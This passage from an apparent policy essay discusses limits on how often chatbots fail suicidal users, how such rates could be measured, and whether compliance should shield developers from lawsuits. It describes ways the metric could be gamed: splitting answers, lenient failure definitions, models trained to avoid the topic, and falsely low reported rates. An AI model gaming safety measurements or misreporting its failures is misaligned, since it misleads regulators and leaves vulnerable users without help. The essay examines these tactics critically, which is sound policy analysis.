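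The regulator could measure the failure rate much more accurately after release. A sample of 20 million replies, less than 1% of a day's traffic on ChatGPT, would contain about 1,000 failures if the model were exactly at the limit, and chance would change this count by only about 3%. The limit would therefore work better as a condition for keeping a model in use than as a test for releasing it, though the failures would have reached real users before the regulator counted them.

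### The case against

A stricter limit would be harder to enforce before release. One failure per million replies, for example, is a lower rate than OpenAI's simulations can detect. OpenAI recommends adversarial testing for dangers this rare. Such tests can find a failure, but they can't show how often it will happen in ordinary use.

Developers could also meet a limit without making anyone safer. If the rate is measured per message, a chatbot can nearly halve it by splitting each answer into two harmless-looking parts. A regulator could prevent this by measuring the rate per vulnerable user. Since even experts disagree about which replies are acceptable, a company could also choose a lenient definition of failure, which a regulator could prevent by using independent graders. A company could also train the model to avoid the subject of suicide, which would lower the count of failures but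 leave more people without help. To prevent that, a regulator would need a way to count the people the chatbot failed to help.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good objection to writing particular tests into a statute, but a weaker one to setting a limit on injuries or on a well-known type of failure, since encouraging suicide will be harmful no matter how models change. But lawmakers can't set a limit in advance for a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet.

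Another objection is about who has the right to choose the number. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung thought regulators had the most legitimate claim to set risk limits, because the public bears the risk and the company gets much of the profit. Under the EU's Code, the developer has to say whether governments and other outsiders influence its decision, but doesn't have to let them. Elected officials who set a number would also have to admit that they were accepting some deaths. Refusing to set one wouldn't prevent those deaths, and would leave the developer to decide in private, without having to defend its decision to anyone until it is sued.

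### Should compliance protect a developer from lawsuits?

A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it meets a stated standard. The two California laws and the RAISE Act don't provide one, and the RAISE Act expressly preserves people's existing rights to sue. According to AI Frontiers, California's SB 813, proposed in 2025, would have shielded developers that followed standards written by approved third parties, even if those standards were not part of the law.

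Hyperdimensional describes two other versions. Developers could accept a central regulator, perhaps like the FDA, in return for strict limits on their liability. Alternatively, companies or a standards body could write best practices, and any company that followed them would be protected. A startup with a better idea could ignore the practices and rely on insurance. The first version risks political interference, and courts might erode the protection in the second.

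The newsletter's more ambitious proposal would replace many lawsuits with contracts that AI systems negotiate for each business use. A developer might offer to cover large losses for a florist but much smaller ones for a hospital. Developers who took part would be protected from tort claims. This could suit a hospital with lawyers, but a suicidal teenager cannot realistically bargain over risk. Someone attacked by a chatbot's user has no contract, although the proposal would allow contracts to include compensation for bystanders.

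Safe harbours could give companies less reason to avoid looking for failures, by assuring them that their test results wouldn't lead to punitive damages. Clear standards would also help smaller developers, which can't afford years of litigation over what a jury might consider reasonable.

A safe harbour could lead a developer to stop improving its system once it qualifies. In the earlier example, 1% of at-risk users received a failing reply each week, and retraining the model for $50 million would have prevented 61 injuries a year. If a law gave full immunity to any developer with a failure rate of 1% or less, this developer could skip the retraining and owe nothing. A safe harbour based on process could be worse, because a company might run every required test and ignore the results. AI Frontiers warns that an emphasis on procedure can lead to "accountability theatre", in which companies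 produce paperwork without becoming safer.

AI Frontiers also describes a Rhode Island bill that took nearly the opposite approach. It would have made developers liable for injuries to people other than the user if a human who did the same thing would have been negligent. Courts would have judged the single reply or action, so a low failure rate would have been no defence. This would have stopped companies from escaping liability by replacing careless employees with models that make the same mistakes. But it would not have helped injured users, who include most of the suicidal people in these cases.

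Full immunity seems hard to justify while nobody knows how many injuries a given failure rate causes. A limited safe harbour could protect developers only from punitive damages, if they publish their failure rates, let outsiders check them and act on the findings. Injured people could still claim compensation. This would still depend on good enforcement, because a company that reported falsely low rates would gain protection it didn't deserve.
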